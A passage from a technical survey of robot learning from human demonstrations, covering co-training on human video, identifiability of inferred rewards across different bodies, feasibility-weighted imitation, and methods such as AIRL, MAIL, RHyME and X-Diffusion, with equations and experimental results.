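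In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained world-action models, which predict future video as well as actions, on up to 50,000 hours of human video. After all the models received the same robot training, success in unfamiliar simulated conditions rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of human video, and rose faster when the range of tasks and scenes also grew. In a separate experiment on real robots, adding 45,900 hours of human data to a fixed 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 tasks without task-specific training from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent. The team is releasing its data and code.

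This is good evidence that human data helps, but it doesn't show that scale makes alignment unnecessary, because a person decided before training which part of a hand's motion corresponds to a gripper's. Ma and colleagues convert every hand movement to the same camera and wrist axes. Where the data include finger positions, they also derive the gripper's opening from the distance between thumb and index finger, as *Phantom* does.

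Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, tested which parts of a movement benefit from more human video. They kept the robot data fixed and used between 1 and 100 per cent of about 1,850 hours of human video. With more video, the error in predicting the path of the robot's wrist fell by 10 to 20 per cent, depending on the model and the robot data. The errors for wrist rotation and fingertip pose showed no consistent decline, which the researchers suggest is due to differences between the bodies and errors in tracking the hand. In the pen example, a person's videos would help a robot learn to carry something from the table to the cup, but might not help much with how to hold it.

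The effect on task success was modest. In simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent for a VLA and from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent for a world-action model. With 240 attempts per result, each gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, although the improvement in both models is some further evidence of a real effect.

### Comparing the two claims

A fair test would train policies with narrow and broad robot pretraining, each with and without an alignment loss, on the same data and tasks. The studies above cover only three of these four combinations.

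| Robot pretraining | No alignment loss | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Human data gave no benefit in the tests of Kareer and colleagues; some benefit in those of *EgoBridge* and Liu and Song | Better than plain co-training on the same data in both *EgoBridge* and Liu and Song |
| Broad | Clear benefit in the tests of Kareer and colleagues | No matched comparison |

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. *EgoBridge* found that plain co-training leaves human and robot features in separate groups, as Kareer and colleagues saw in policies with little pretraining. Simar Kareer, Judy Hoffman and Danfei Xu worked on both papers. With a few hundred robot demonstrations of one task, policies did better with an alignment loss in the matched comparisons. With a large and varied robot dataset, human data can help without that loss, but none of these studies measured whether adding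 it would help further.

Training on many images doesn't seem to substitute for training on many robots. DINOv2 learned from a huge range of ordinary images and still failed to transfer between robot arms. Liu and Song started from a large video generator, and alignment still improved their results. If broad training does close the gap, the training data probably has to include a variety of robots acting. That data is expensive to collect, which is why human video was supposed to replace it.

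### A policy that works may not contain the goal

All of these systems return policies. The co-training loss compares a predicted movement with a recorded one; it doesn't measure how well the eggs are sorted. A policy could have learned that white eggs belong in the left carton, or only that a wrist holding a white egg moves left. Either way, it would get the same score as long as the cartons stay where they were in training.

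A test could tell them apart by starting with a brown egg already in the left carton. A learner that represented the person's objective would have a reason to take the egg out, but one that had copied the movements would have no example to follow, since people who sort correctly never need to remove one. The published test starts with all twelve eggs in a bowl and counts how many end up in the right place, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of learner.

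Language also supplies part of the goal. For Kareer and colleagues, annotators described each step of the human videos, so the policy didn't have to infer what the person was doing from the movements alone. The goal-conditioned model of Ma and colleagues receives a more explicit goal, an image of the desired result, and can follow images taken from a person's viewpoint. But someone has to provide that image, and the model doesn't infer the desired result from a person's behaviour.

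Unlike a reward such as that of Zakka and colleagues, a co-trained policy can't score a new robot's attempts at the task. It only outputs commands, and if the robot's body can't carry them out, the policy doesn't show what else would have satisfied the person.

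## Does the inferred reward describe the task or the demonstrator's body?

A reward function can score the behaviour of an agent whose body never appeared in the demonstrations, but the score is useful only if the reward describes the task. Every demonstration also reflects the demonstrator's body, because an agent's behaviour depends on both its goal and what its body makes easy.

Someone who scoops up the pens, for example, may prefer scooping or may just find it convenient. Someone using tweezers can't scoop, so if she fills the cup, she shows that a full cup is worth having without scooping, but not whether scooping adds any value. Testing that would require a demonstrator who can scoop but finds it awkward, such as a person wearing a thick glove. If that person scoops anyway, she probably values scooping itself.

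Economics has a version of this problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas's argument that models fitted to people's decisions under one policy become unreliable when the policy changes, because people adapt. To predict their decisions under the new policy, we need to know their goals.

### A reward that fits only one body

Suppose we give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

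$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses it when it leaves. Over an endless run, these gains and losses cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. According to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that no other class of changes is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if we don't know the dynamics.

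For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A. From either state, the demonstrator's command R leads to B and its command L leads to A. We set the potential to 2 in B and 0 in A. The learner has the same two commands with their effects swapped, so R leads to A and L leads to B.

| State and command | Demonstrator goes to | Learner goes to | True reward | Shaped reward |
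|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, R | B | A | 0 | 1.8 |
| A, L | A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B, R | B | A | 1 | 0.8 |
| B, L | A | B | 1 | −1 |

The demonstrator should always press R under both rewards, which earns it a discounted total of 9 starting from A. Under the shaped reward, the learner can press R in A, stay there and collect 1.8 at every step, for a total of 18, whereas moving to B and staying there would give it a total of −9. It therefore stays in A forever and never earns any true reward. Under the true reward, it would move to B.

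The problem arises because the shaped reward is written as a table of states and commands. The 1.8 was a reward for arriving in B, but the table attaches it to pressing R. If the learner instead applied the formula to the state it reaches, it would get the 1.8 for pressing L and would go to B. Cao and colleagues note more generally that shaping expressed through the next state preserves the best policies in every MDP without entropy regularisation.

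Using the value function as the potential removes the task from the table completely. The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally, which is 9 in A and 10 in B. The shaped reward is then 0 for R and −0.9 for L in both states, so it amounts to an instruction to press R. Fu and colleagues show that adversarial imitation learns the entropy-regularised version of this reward if the reward can depend freely on states and actions. Such a reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but is useless to a learner with different controls.

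### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), separates the task from the shaping inside the discriminator:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, $g$ is the reward network and $h$ is a network that can learn the shaping. After training, we keep $g$ and discard $h$. Because $g$ receives only the state, its output can't depend on the command.

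If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant. The result also assumes that the demonstrator maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices. Such a demonstrator prefers better actions but sometimes tries worse ones, and we can infer how much worse an action is from how often the demonstrator chooses it. In the two-state example with $\lambda=1$, the demonstrator would press R about 71 per cent of the time. If B were worth 2 instead of 1, it would press R about 86 per cent of the time. A perfect demonstrator would press R every time in both cases, so we could learn only that B is worth more than A.

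Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state. *f-IRL* (2020) extends the guarantee to a method that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state.

The dynamics must also let us distinguish the reward for being in a state from the value of the states that follow. Fu and colleagues require any two states to be linked by a chain in which each consecutive pair can directly follow the same state. Cao and colleagues point out that this isn't enough if the agent has only one action, since its behaviour then reveals nothing about the reward, and they give an exact condition that takes the available actions into account.

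Suppose a demonstrator's body makes it alternate between holding a pen and having an empty hand, whatever action it takes. Adding 1 to the reward for holding a pen and subtracting $1/0.9$ from the reward for an empty hand wouldn't change its behaviour. But with the changed reward, a learner that can keep holding a pen might never let go.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in simulation. In one test, they learned the reward in a small maze, then moved the walls to block the demonstrator's route. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the learner to the goal. In another, a four-legged "ant" demonstrated running, and the learner had two of its legs shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, and scored 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored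 315.5. The inferred reward therefore described enough of the task to produce a new gait, but the new policy scored far below the one trained on the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the body stays the same. On a simulated half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, although the difference was small for a swimmer.

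I expect effort to be the more serious problem with human demonstrations. People avoid tiring movements, and effort depends on actions as well as states. If a person scoops up five pens at once only to save effort, a learner limited to state-only rewards has to account for the scoop in some other way, perhaps by giving a high value to states with five pens in the air. The inferred reward would then still reflect the demonstrator's hand, even though it contains no commands.

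### What a second body adds

Cao and colleagues work out what one demonstrator leaves open if the reward may also depend on actions. Let $\pi_E$ be the policy of an entropy-regularised demonstrator and $P_E$ its dynamics. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes $\pi_E$ optimal and $v$ its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_E(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

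We can learn nothing about $v$ from the policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards but only $n(k-1)$ independent action probabilities, so $n$ numbers remain free. In the two-state example, there are four unknown rewards and two free numbers. One is a constant added to every reward, which is harmless, and the other can produce the shaped table above. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general state and action spaces. With fixed dynamics and a fixed starting distribution, we still can't determine the shaping or the rewards for things the demonstrator never does.

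Suppose a second demonstrator has the same reward but swapped controls, and it mostly presses L and goes to B. The shaped table predicts that it should mostly press R and stay in A, so we can reject the table. The two demonstrators are equally skilled. The second is informative because pressing R keeps it in A, whereas for the first, pressing R and reaching B always go together.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of demonstrator $i$'s transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ the identity matrix. Two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

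$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

The rank is the number of independent columns. It can't reach $2n$, because a constant added to the reward never changes behaviour. For the two demonstrators with opposite controls, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9&0.1&0\\0&0.1&-0.9&1\\0.1&0&1&-0.9\\-0.9&1&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

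The matrix has rank 3, which is $2\cdot2-1$, so the two demonstrators together are enough to identify the reward. If the two demonstrators were identical, the rank would be 2, however many recordings we had of each.

Rolland and colleagues found that all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and five actions, passed the test. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also pass it if they discount future rewards differently, but we then need to know their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that assuming the wrong discount factors can exclude the true reward from the set of solutions, and that a more varied group of demonstrators makes both the discount factors and the reward easier to infer.

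Some parts of a reward can't be inferred from any number of demonstrators. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. For example, a person filling a cup can't control the daylight, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she likes it. This usually won't affect what a robot should do, unless the robot can change the daylight by closing the blinds.

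We may not need the full reward to train a particular learner. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from two demonstrators gives the learner an optimal policy if watching a third demonstrator with the learner's own dynamics would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never fully identifiable, but after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, more demonstrators did not narrow it down further, and the inferred reward worked under a new pattern.

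It also helps to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. In a 400-state model of a firm's investments, two demonstrators were not enough to determine the reward when its form was unrestricted. The same two were enough to determine it exactly when Rolland and colleagues assumed that it depended only on sales, existing capital and new investment.

These theorems cover less of the cross-embodiment problem than the phrase "different experts" suggests. The two demonstrators must share the same states and actions, though an action can have different effects for each. A hand and a pair of tweezers don't meet this condition until someone supplies a correspondence between them. Describing both by the positions of the pens gives them shared states, but those positions may not be enough to predict what happens next.

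### How different should the demonstrators be?

The rank test assumes we know each demonstrator's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, we can only find a reward under which the demonstrators look nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can be badly wrong even when the demonstrators pass the test.

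Their example also has two states, worth 1 and 0. One demonstrator's actions have no effect on where it goes, and the other's have almost none. Both behave nearly the same whether they want to reach the rewarding state or avoid it, so reversing the sign of the true reward gives a reward that still explains their behavior almost perfectly. A learner with real control over its movements that optimized this reversed reward would avoid the state the demonstrators wanted.

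Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms that leave one demonstrator's behaviour unchanged form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane, in the space of all rewards. A second demonstrator with different dynamics has a different subspace. Both contain the constant rewards, so the first angle between them is always zero, and the relevant one is the second, $\theta$. If both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, then under any dynamics the learner loses at most

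$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

measured by the true reward and including the entropy term. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the form of regularisation and on the problem.

For the demonstrators with opposite controls, $\theta$ is about 84 degrees, close to the maximum of 90. If the second demonstrator instead has the same controls as the first, except that one command in ten has the opposite effect, the pair still passes the rank test, but $\theta$ is only about 6 degrees. With the same constants, the guaranteed limit on the loss is then about 150 times as large as for the first pair. A second demonstrator who is almost identical to the first may therefore be nearly useless in practice, even though the reward can be identified in theory.

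Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found the same pattern in a simulated grid, where the wind blew north for one demonstrator and east for the other. Stronger winds made the demonstrators' dynamics differ more, and the inferred reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with rearranged controls. They used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, far more than most robot experiments could collect.

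The guarantee is too loose for deciding how many videos to film. With the usual form of entropy, a discount factor of 0.9, a regularisation weight of 1 and rewards no larger than 1, the formula contains a factor of $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. They also prove that a reward from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to a learner with sufficiently similar dynamics, so one demonstrator may be enough for a nearly identical robot.

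If we can choose our demonstrators, it helps to pick ones that differ in useful ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose the dynamics in which an expert demonstrates, so that the inferred reward transfers after few demonstrations. It measures success by the worst loss over a set of dynamics and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the pen task, a similar approach might favour filming a gloved hand over another bare one.

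### Reading the demonstration with the wrong dynamics

A learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's dynamics may interpret the demonstration as if it came from a body like its own. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, put a limit on the resulting loss. They measure the difference between the two dynamics by the state and action for which the predictions differ most:

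$$d(P_L,P_E)=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_L(s'\mid s,a)-P_E(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

The learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did, and infers a reward that explains those visits under its own dynamics. Let $V_{\text{same}}$ be its performance on the true task when the demonstrator shares its dynamics, and $V_{\text{diff}}$ its performance when the demonstrator doesn't. Then

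$$\big|V_{\text{same}}-V_{\text{diff}}\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d(P_L,P_E)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of the true reward in any state. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so no smaller one holds in general.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the right side is $90\,d$. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when $d$ is below one ninth. If the dynamics differ only because some of the learner's commands lead to the wrong state, fewer than about one command in 18 can do so. A hand and a gripper differ far more than that, so the bound is more useful for two robots of the same make, or for judging how accurate a simulator of the demonstrator has to be.

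Their remedy prepares the learner for dynamics other than its own. It must match the demonstrator's visits under the least favourable dynamics in the set

$$\big\{\alpha P_L+(1-\alpha)\bar P\big\}$$

where $\bar P$ can be any dynamics at all and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.9$, the set contains dynamics up to a distance of 0.2 from the learner's own. Training under all of them separately would be impractical, so Viano and colleagues recast the problem as a game in which an opponent controls a share $1-\alpha$ of the learner's actions. The learner can then train entirely in its own environment.

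In Viano and colleagues' experiments on finite and continuous problems, this robust learner performed more stably than the standard one when the dynamics differed. Its robustness makes the policy safer but doesn't identify the reward. They acknowledge that when the demonstrator's dynamics are unknown, a learner can't determine which of several candidate rewards reflects the demonstrator's intention.

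### Averaging over bodies instead

The visual methods in earlier sections rarely try to infer what was easy for the demonstrator. Some correspondence methods learn one agent's dynamics, but they use them to match states, not to distinguish what the demonstrator preferred from what was easy for it. XIRL rewards closeness to images of the finished task. It trains on demonstrations from several bodies and relies on the differences between them to remove whatever is specific to one body.

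XIRL satisfies one of the conditions above because its reward depends on an image, not a command, so swapped controls would do no harm. However, the guarantee for AIRL also requires the demonstrator's behaviour to be optimal under the inferred reward, and XIRL includes no check for this. XIRL's reward could be high for a state that every demonstrator could easily have reached but chose to avoid.

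Averaging also treats what is easy for most demonstrators as what they prefer. Suppose filling a far cup is worth 10 to everyone and filling a near cup is worth 8. Nine demonstrators have short arms, and the effort of reaching the far cup lowers its value to them by 5, so they fill the near one. The tenth has a long arm and fills the far one. If the embedding keeps the two cups apart, XIRL's average goal lies nine tenths of the way from the far cup to the near one. If it merges them, the learner has no reason to prefer either. A method that modelled effort would give the tenth demonstrator much more weight, because she is the only one whose reach didn't affect her choice.

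Using many demonstrators helps separate the task from the body only where their bodies differ, and nearly everyone has a hand that can scoop. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's terms, people's dynamics are similar, so we would probably learn less about the scoop from many more bare-handed demonstrators than from a few who wear gloves or use tongs. This is a reason to doubt that human video alone can isolate the task, however many hours we collect.

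XIRL's tests with a held-out body are still good evidence that averaging can work. But every demonstrator in those tests wanted all the blocks in the zone and could put them there, so none had to settle for an easier result. A harder test would include demonstrators who settle for an easier result than the one they prefer, and then train a learner that can achieve either result equally easily.

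## What if the learner cannot do what was shown?

How much a learner can take from a demonstration depends on how much of it the learner's body can reproduce. Sometimes the learner can reach all the recorded states, but only through different actions. In *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration* (Salhotra, Liu and Sukhatme, 2023), a simulated agent with three pickers (simplified grippers) puts three boxes in place with one pick-and-place action. An agent with one picker can produce the same arrangement in three actions.

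In other tasks, the learner can achieve the outcome but can't copy the movement that produced it. In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021), a seven-jointed arm puts a book in the free part of a shelf, moving it either over the books already there or around them. The learner is a version of the arm with three working joints, which moves in a single plane. It can't go around the books, but it can still put the new one in the right place.

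The outcome itself may also be impossible for the learner. Salhotra and colleagues give the example of a flimsy bag with two handles, which may need two hands at once to stay open.

Which of these cases applies depends on what we record. If we also record the three boxes in mid-air, the agent with one picker can no longer reach every recorded state, because it can't move three boxes at once. The choice of granularity determined whether the chess King had to follow the Queen's path, and it also affects whether the learner can copy a demonstration.

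Kim and colleagues point out that no useful map between two bodies exists if the task needs joints that only the demonstrator has. This follows from their definition of a correct map, not from an experiment. The small arm lacks four joints. It doesn't need them to shelve a book, but it would need them to carry the book around the other books. So we have to decide whether the route is part of the task before we can apply the condition.

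### Ignoring what the learner cannot follow

A demonstration is feasible if, at every step, the learner has some action that leads from one recorded state to the next. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, score demonstrations by how close they come to this. They train an inverse dynamics model on the learner's random movements. The learner then starts from the first state of a demonstration $\xi$, and at each step the model picks the action that should bring it to the next demonstrated state. The result is the learner's own attempt, $\xi'$. If $F(\xi,\xi')$ is the average distance between corresponding states, the feasibility score is

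$$w_f(\xi)=\min\left(1,\;\max\left(0,\;\frac{d_{\max}-F(\xi,\xi')}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}\right)\right)$$

The lower threshold, $d_{\min}$, is the smallest distance that the model produces on movements the learner has made. The upper threshold, $d_{\max}$, comes from disturbing such movements slightly at every step. A demonstration whose distance falls between the two is nearly feasible and keeps part of its weight.

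A feasible demonstration can still be a bad one, so Cao and Sadigh add an optimality score:

$$w_o(\xi)=\exp\left(-\frac{\big(\eta_\xi-\eta^*(s_0)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad w(\xi)=w_f(\xi)\,w_o(\xi)$$

Here $\eta_\xi$ is the total reward of the demonstration, $\eta^*(s_0)$ is the highest total among feasible demonstrations that start nearby, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. The comparison uses nearby starts because a car that begins next to its goal gets more reward than one that begins far away, although both show useful driving. Training samples each demonstration in proportion to $w$. The learner doesn't need the reward function, but somebody has to supply the total reward of every demonstration, so part of the task's definition comes from outside the demonstrations.

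The simulated tests used a one-jointed arm that turns in only one direction, a car with a fixed speed, a swimmer with a locked joint and a four-legged "ant" with restricted legs. In another test, run both in simulation and on a real robot, the learner was a three-jointed arm that had to lower an object to a table without hitting an obstacle. Its 1,000 demonstrations included 10 good and 495 poor ones by the same arm, and 495 good ones by an arm with all seven joints. The swimmer's data had the same proportions. The table gives average returns (higher is better).

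| Weighting | Swimmer, back joint locked | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility and optimality | 122 | −979 | −500 |
| Optimality only | 63 | −1,124 | −902 |
| Feasibility only | 24 | −1,412 | −1,203 |
| None | 20 | −1,415 | −1,177 |

The best competing method reached −876 on the real arm. Using feasibility alone made almost no difference, presumably because it can't reject the learner's poor demonstrations, which are all feasible. The mixture also contained ten good demonstrations by the learner's own body. The full method could have succeeded largely by finding those ten, so the result is weaker evidence that it learned anything from the seven-jointed arm.

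### Letting the learner try

Cao, Hao and colleagues object that an accurate inverse dynamics model can be hard to learn. They replace it with a separate decision process, which they call a feasibility MDP. It has the learner's states, actions and dynamics, but the only reward is for staying close to the demonstration. If $s_t^d$ is the demonstrated state at step $t$, the reward for moving to $s_{t+1}$ and the resulting feasibility score are

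$$r_f=-\|s_{t+1}-s^d_{t+1}\|, \qquad w(\xi)=\exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t \gamma_f^{\,t}\,\|s_t-s_t^d\|-C}{\sigma}\right)$$

Reinforcement learning finds the policy that follows the demonstrations as closely as the learner's body allows, and the remaining distance determines the score. The constant $C$ is the highest total over all the demonstrations. For example, if the best attempts at three demonstrations have totals of −1, −2 and −9, and $\sigma$ is 2, the demonstrations' weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.02.

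A learner that leaves the demonstrated path early tends to drift further away, which would make every infeasible demonstration look equally infeasible. The discount factor $\gamma_f$, set to 0.9, counters this by giving later deviations less weight. The drawback is that a deviation at step 50 has only about half a per cent of its full weight, so a demonstration that becomes impossible only at the end can still score well.

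The researchers varied joint limits, foot friction, leg strength and gravity in four simulated environments. In the main tests, most of the demonstrations came from bodies very unlike the learner's. The learning swimmer, which could bend its back joint by only 10 degrees, earned an average of 74.9 with the new score, 49.0 with the earlier feasibility score and 31.2 with ordinary adversarial imitation. The new score's advantage over the earlier one wasn't statistically significant for the swimmer or the half-cheetah. A two-legged walker with very high foot friction earned 3,144 with the new score and 261 with unweighted imitation.

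Copying the demonstrations more closely made the results worse. SAIL, the state-matching method that had beaten GAMA in Kim and colleagues' tests, scored only 0.6 on the swimmer. Cao, Hao and colleagues explain that it follows the demonstrated states more strictly than adversarial imitation does, including states the learner can't reach. All the methods' returns fell as Cao, Hao and colleagues added more demonstrations from the very different bodies. They also tried Zhang and colleagues' dynamics-based translation, which scored 5.3. The comparison put that method at a disadvantage, because it is designed to use random movements from both bodies and received only demonstrations from one of them.

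For the bookshelf task, the three-jointed learner had 43 demonstrations by the seven-jointed arm and five by an arm with the same three joints. On the real robot, weighting by feasibility gave a significantly higher return and success rate than the other methods. Its average return was 2,746, close to the demonstrations' 2,531. The standard deviation was 2,712, with 5,000 points awarded for a success and 10,000 deducted for a collision, so some attempts probably still failed.

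### What a filter throws away

Both scores apply to a whole demonstration. If an arm approaches the shelf normally and then swings around the books, the approach loses its weight along with the swing. Cao, Hao and colleagues defend this by noting that their imitation algorithm learns from complete trajectories, but they acknowledge that they haven't solved how to learn from nearly feasible ones.

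An infeasible demonstration can also contain the clearest evidence of the goal. A person who scoops up five pens shows where the pens belong, even though a gripper can't copy the scoop. If all the demonstrators scoop, an absolute threshold like Cao and Sadigh's may leave nothing to learn from. In the newer score, $C$ comes from the most feasible demonstration in the set, so that demonstration always gets a weight of 1, even if the learner can't follow it at all.

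Both methods also compare the demonstrator's states directly with the learner's. They therefore work better for two versions of the same arm than for a hand and a gripper, as do the theorems about several demonstrators.

### Finding another way to the same result

Salhotra and colleagues rework the demonstration instead of rejecting it. Their method, MAIL, uses only the states of the objects and searches for actions by the learner that produce the demonstrated final state $s_{\text{goal}}$:

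$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{H-1}}\|s_{\text{goal}}-s_H\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=P_L(s_t,a_t)$$

The search tries many random action sequences, keeps the best tenth and samples new ones around them. The main tasks involve cloth, which is slow to simulate, so the search uses a learned model of the cloth that runs about 50 times faster. This model is rough, and in a test where the cloth moved 67 centimetres, its prediction was off by 17. The researchers therefore replay the chosen actions in the accurate simulator and record the result, so every repaired demonstration is one the learner can perform.

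In the hardest task, a scripted agent with two pickers lifts a cloth by two corners and hangs it over a plank, but the learner has only one picker. On a scale where 0 is the starting state and 1 is the best possible result, the original demonstrations scored 0.744 and the repaired ones 0.502. Demonstrations programmed directly for one picker scored 0.484, so repairing the demonstrations worked about as well as programming new ones.

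In the same comparison, an adversarial imitation method scored −0.055 when it learned from the original two-picker demonstrations, slightly worse than leaving the cloth alone, and 0.363 when it learned from the repaired ones. Salhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to missing intermediate states, since an agent with one picker has to leave the cloth half hung, which an agent with two rarely does. The demonstrator was a scripted agent, so this isn't direct evidence about human video.

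MAIL then uses the repaired demonstrations to start reinforcement learning from images. The final policy slightly outperformed the two-picker demonstrations. On a real Franka arm with one gripper, it achieved about 80 per cent performance at folding and hanging cloth over 10 attempts, measured by how well the cloth ended up folded or spread rather than by success rate. The demonstrations helped the learner find a solution, but the reward during reinforcement learning was the task's own performance measure, so the learner didn't have to infer from them what a well-hung cloth is. Adding a reward for matching the demonstrated states, together with starting practice from those states, lowered the final performance by around 10 per cent.

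### Finding human clips that match the robot

Another way to avoid impossible actions is to use only actions that a robot has already performed. *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RHyME. The robot watches one video of a person doing several kitchen tasks and then has to do the same ones. It is trained on robot recordings of long sequences and a separate collection of short human clips, with no labels linking the two.

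RHyME cuts each robot recording into short pieces, looks up the human clip closest to each piece, and joins these clips into an imagined human video. The policy then learns to produce the robot's recorded actions when it sees either the robot video or the imagined human one. Human video therefore serves as an instruction and never supplies an action. The distance between a robot clip and a human clip is the optimal transport cost

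$$d=\min_{M}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}M_{ij}$$

where $C_{ij}$ measures how different robot frame $i$ and human frame $j$ are in an embedding, and $M_{ij}$ is the share of weight that matches one to the other. Every frame within a clip has equal total weight. One frame can therefore match several others, which temporal cycle-consistency handles badly. If the demonstrator moves a kettle and switches on a light at once, a robot frame with only the kettle may match that moment and then cycle back to a frame with only the light.

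Kedia and colleagues tested three simulated demonstrators. One differed from the robot only in appearance, another lifted objects that the robot dragged, and the last did two tasks at once. RHyME outperformed XSkill on all three. XSkill is an earlier method that relies on a shared embedding and does not look up clips. When the demonstrator did two tasks at once, the robot completed 53 per cent of the demonstrated tasks using RHyME and 1 per cent using XSkill.

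The real-robot test used a Franka arm, 40 robot recordings and about 15 minutes of human clips. Given ten human videos with new combinations of tasks, RHyME attempted 83 per cent of the tasks and completed 67 per cent, while XSkill attempted 50 per cent and completed 33 per cent. Most of this gain seems to come from switching on the light, which XSkill never attempted and RHyME always attempted, succeeding nine times out of ten. If each video showed three tasks, the light switch accounts for the whole difference in attempts and nine of the ten extra completions.

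RHyME can combine familiar tasks in new ways but can't learn a new one. The robot's recordings must already include each task and the transitions between tasks. *The Imitator Game* (2026) criticises RHyME and similar methods for assuming that the robot's scene largely matches the demonstration, and offers a benchmark in which the two differ by increasing amounts. The criticism is fair for scenes, though RHyME's simulated tests did vary how much the demonstrator's way of working differed from the robot's.

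### Using only the coarse part of a human action

*X-Diffusion* (2025) keeps human actions but blurs them with noise. It builds on diffusion policies, which learn to act by restoring recorded actions that have had random noise added. The network can learn the details of an action when there is little noise, but only its rough direction when there is a lot.

Suppose a person's hand moves 12 centimetres to the right in one step and the robot's gripper moves 10. If we add noise with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, the best possible classifier can tell which body an action came from about 98 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, it is right only 58 per cent of the time, although both actions still usually point to the right. *X-Diffusion* trains a classifier to find the lowest noise level at which a human action can no longer be told apart from a robot's,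 and uses the human action only above that level. The policy therefore learns the details of the movement only from robot data.

This recovers some of what a filter would discard, because even an infeasible action can indicate where to go. Across five manipulation tasks, the method consistently beat both policies trained only on robot data and earlier forms of co-training. The data were limited and came from calibrated cameras, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on ordinary internet video. The classifier also tests whether an action resembles the robot's recordings, which isn't quite the same as whether the robot could perform it, so a feasible movement that no operator recorded would lose its details too.

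### Rewarding what happens to the objects

The learner has more freedom if the reward depends only on the objects and not on the demonstrator's movements, as in the block experiments with effect metrics. Dan, Kedia and Chao (2025), in *X-Sim*, apply this to human video recorded with depth. They reconstruct the scene as a realistic simulation, track how the objects moved, and reward a simulated robot for moving them the same way. The robot learns its own movements through reinforcement learning. When the policy runs on a real robot, they align the robot's camera images with the simulated ones.

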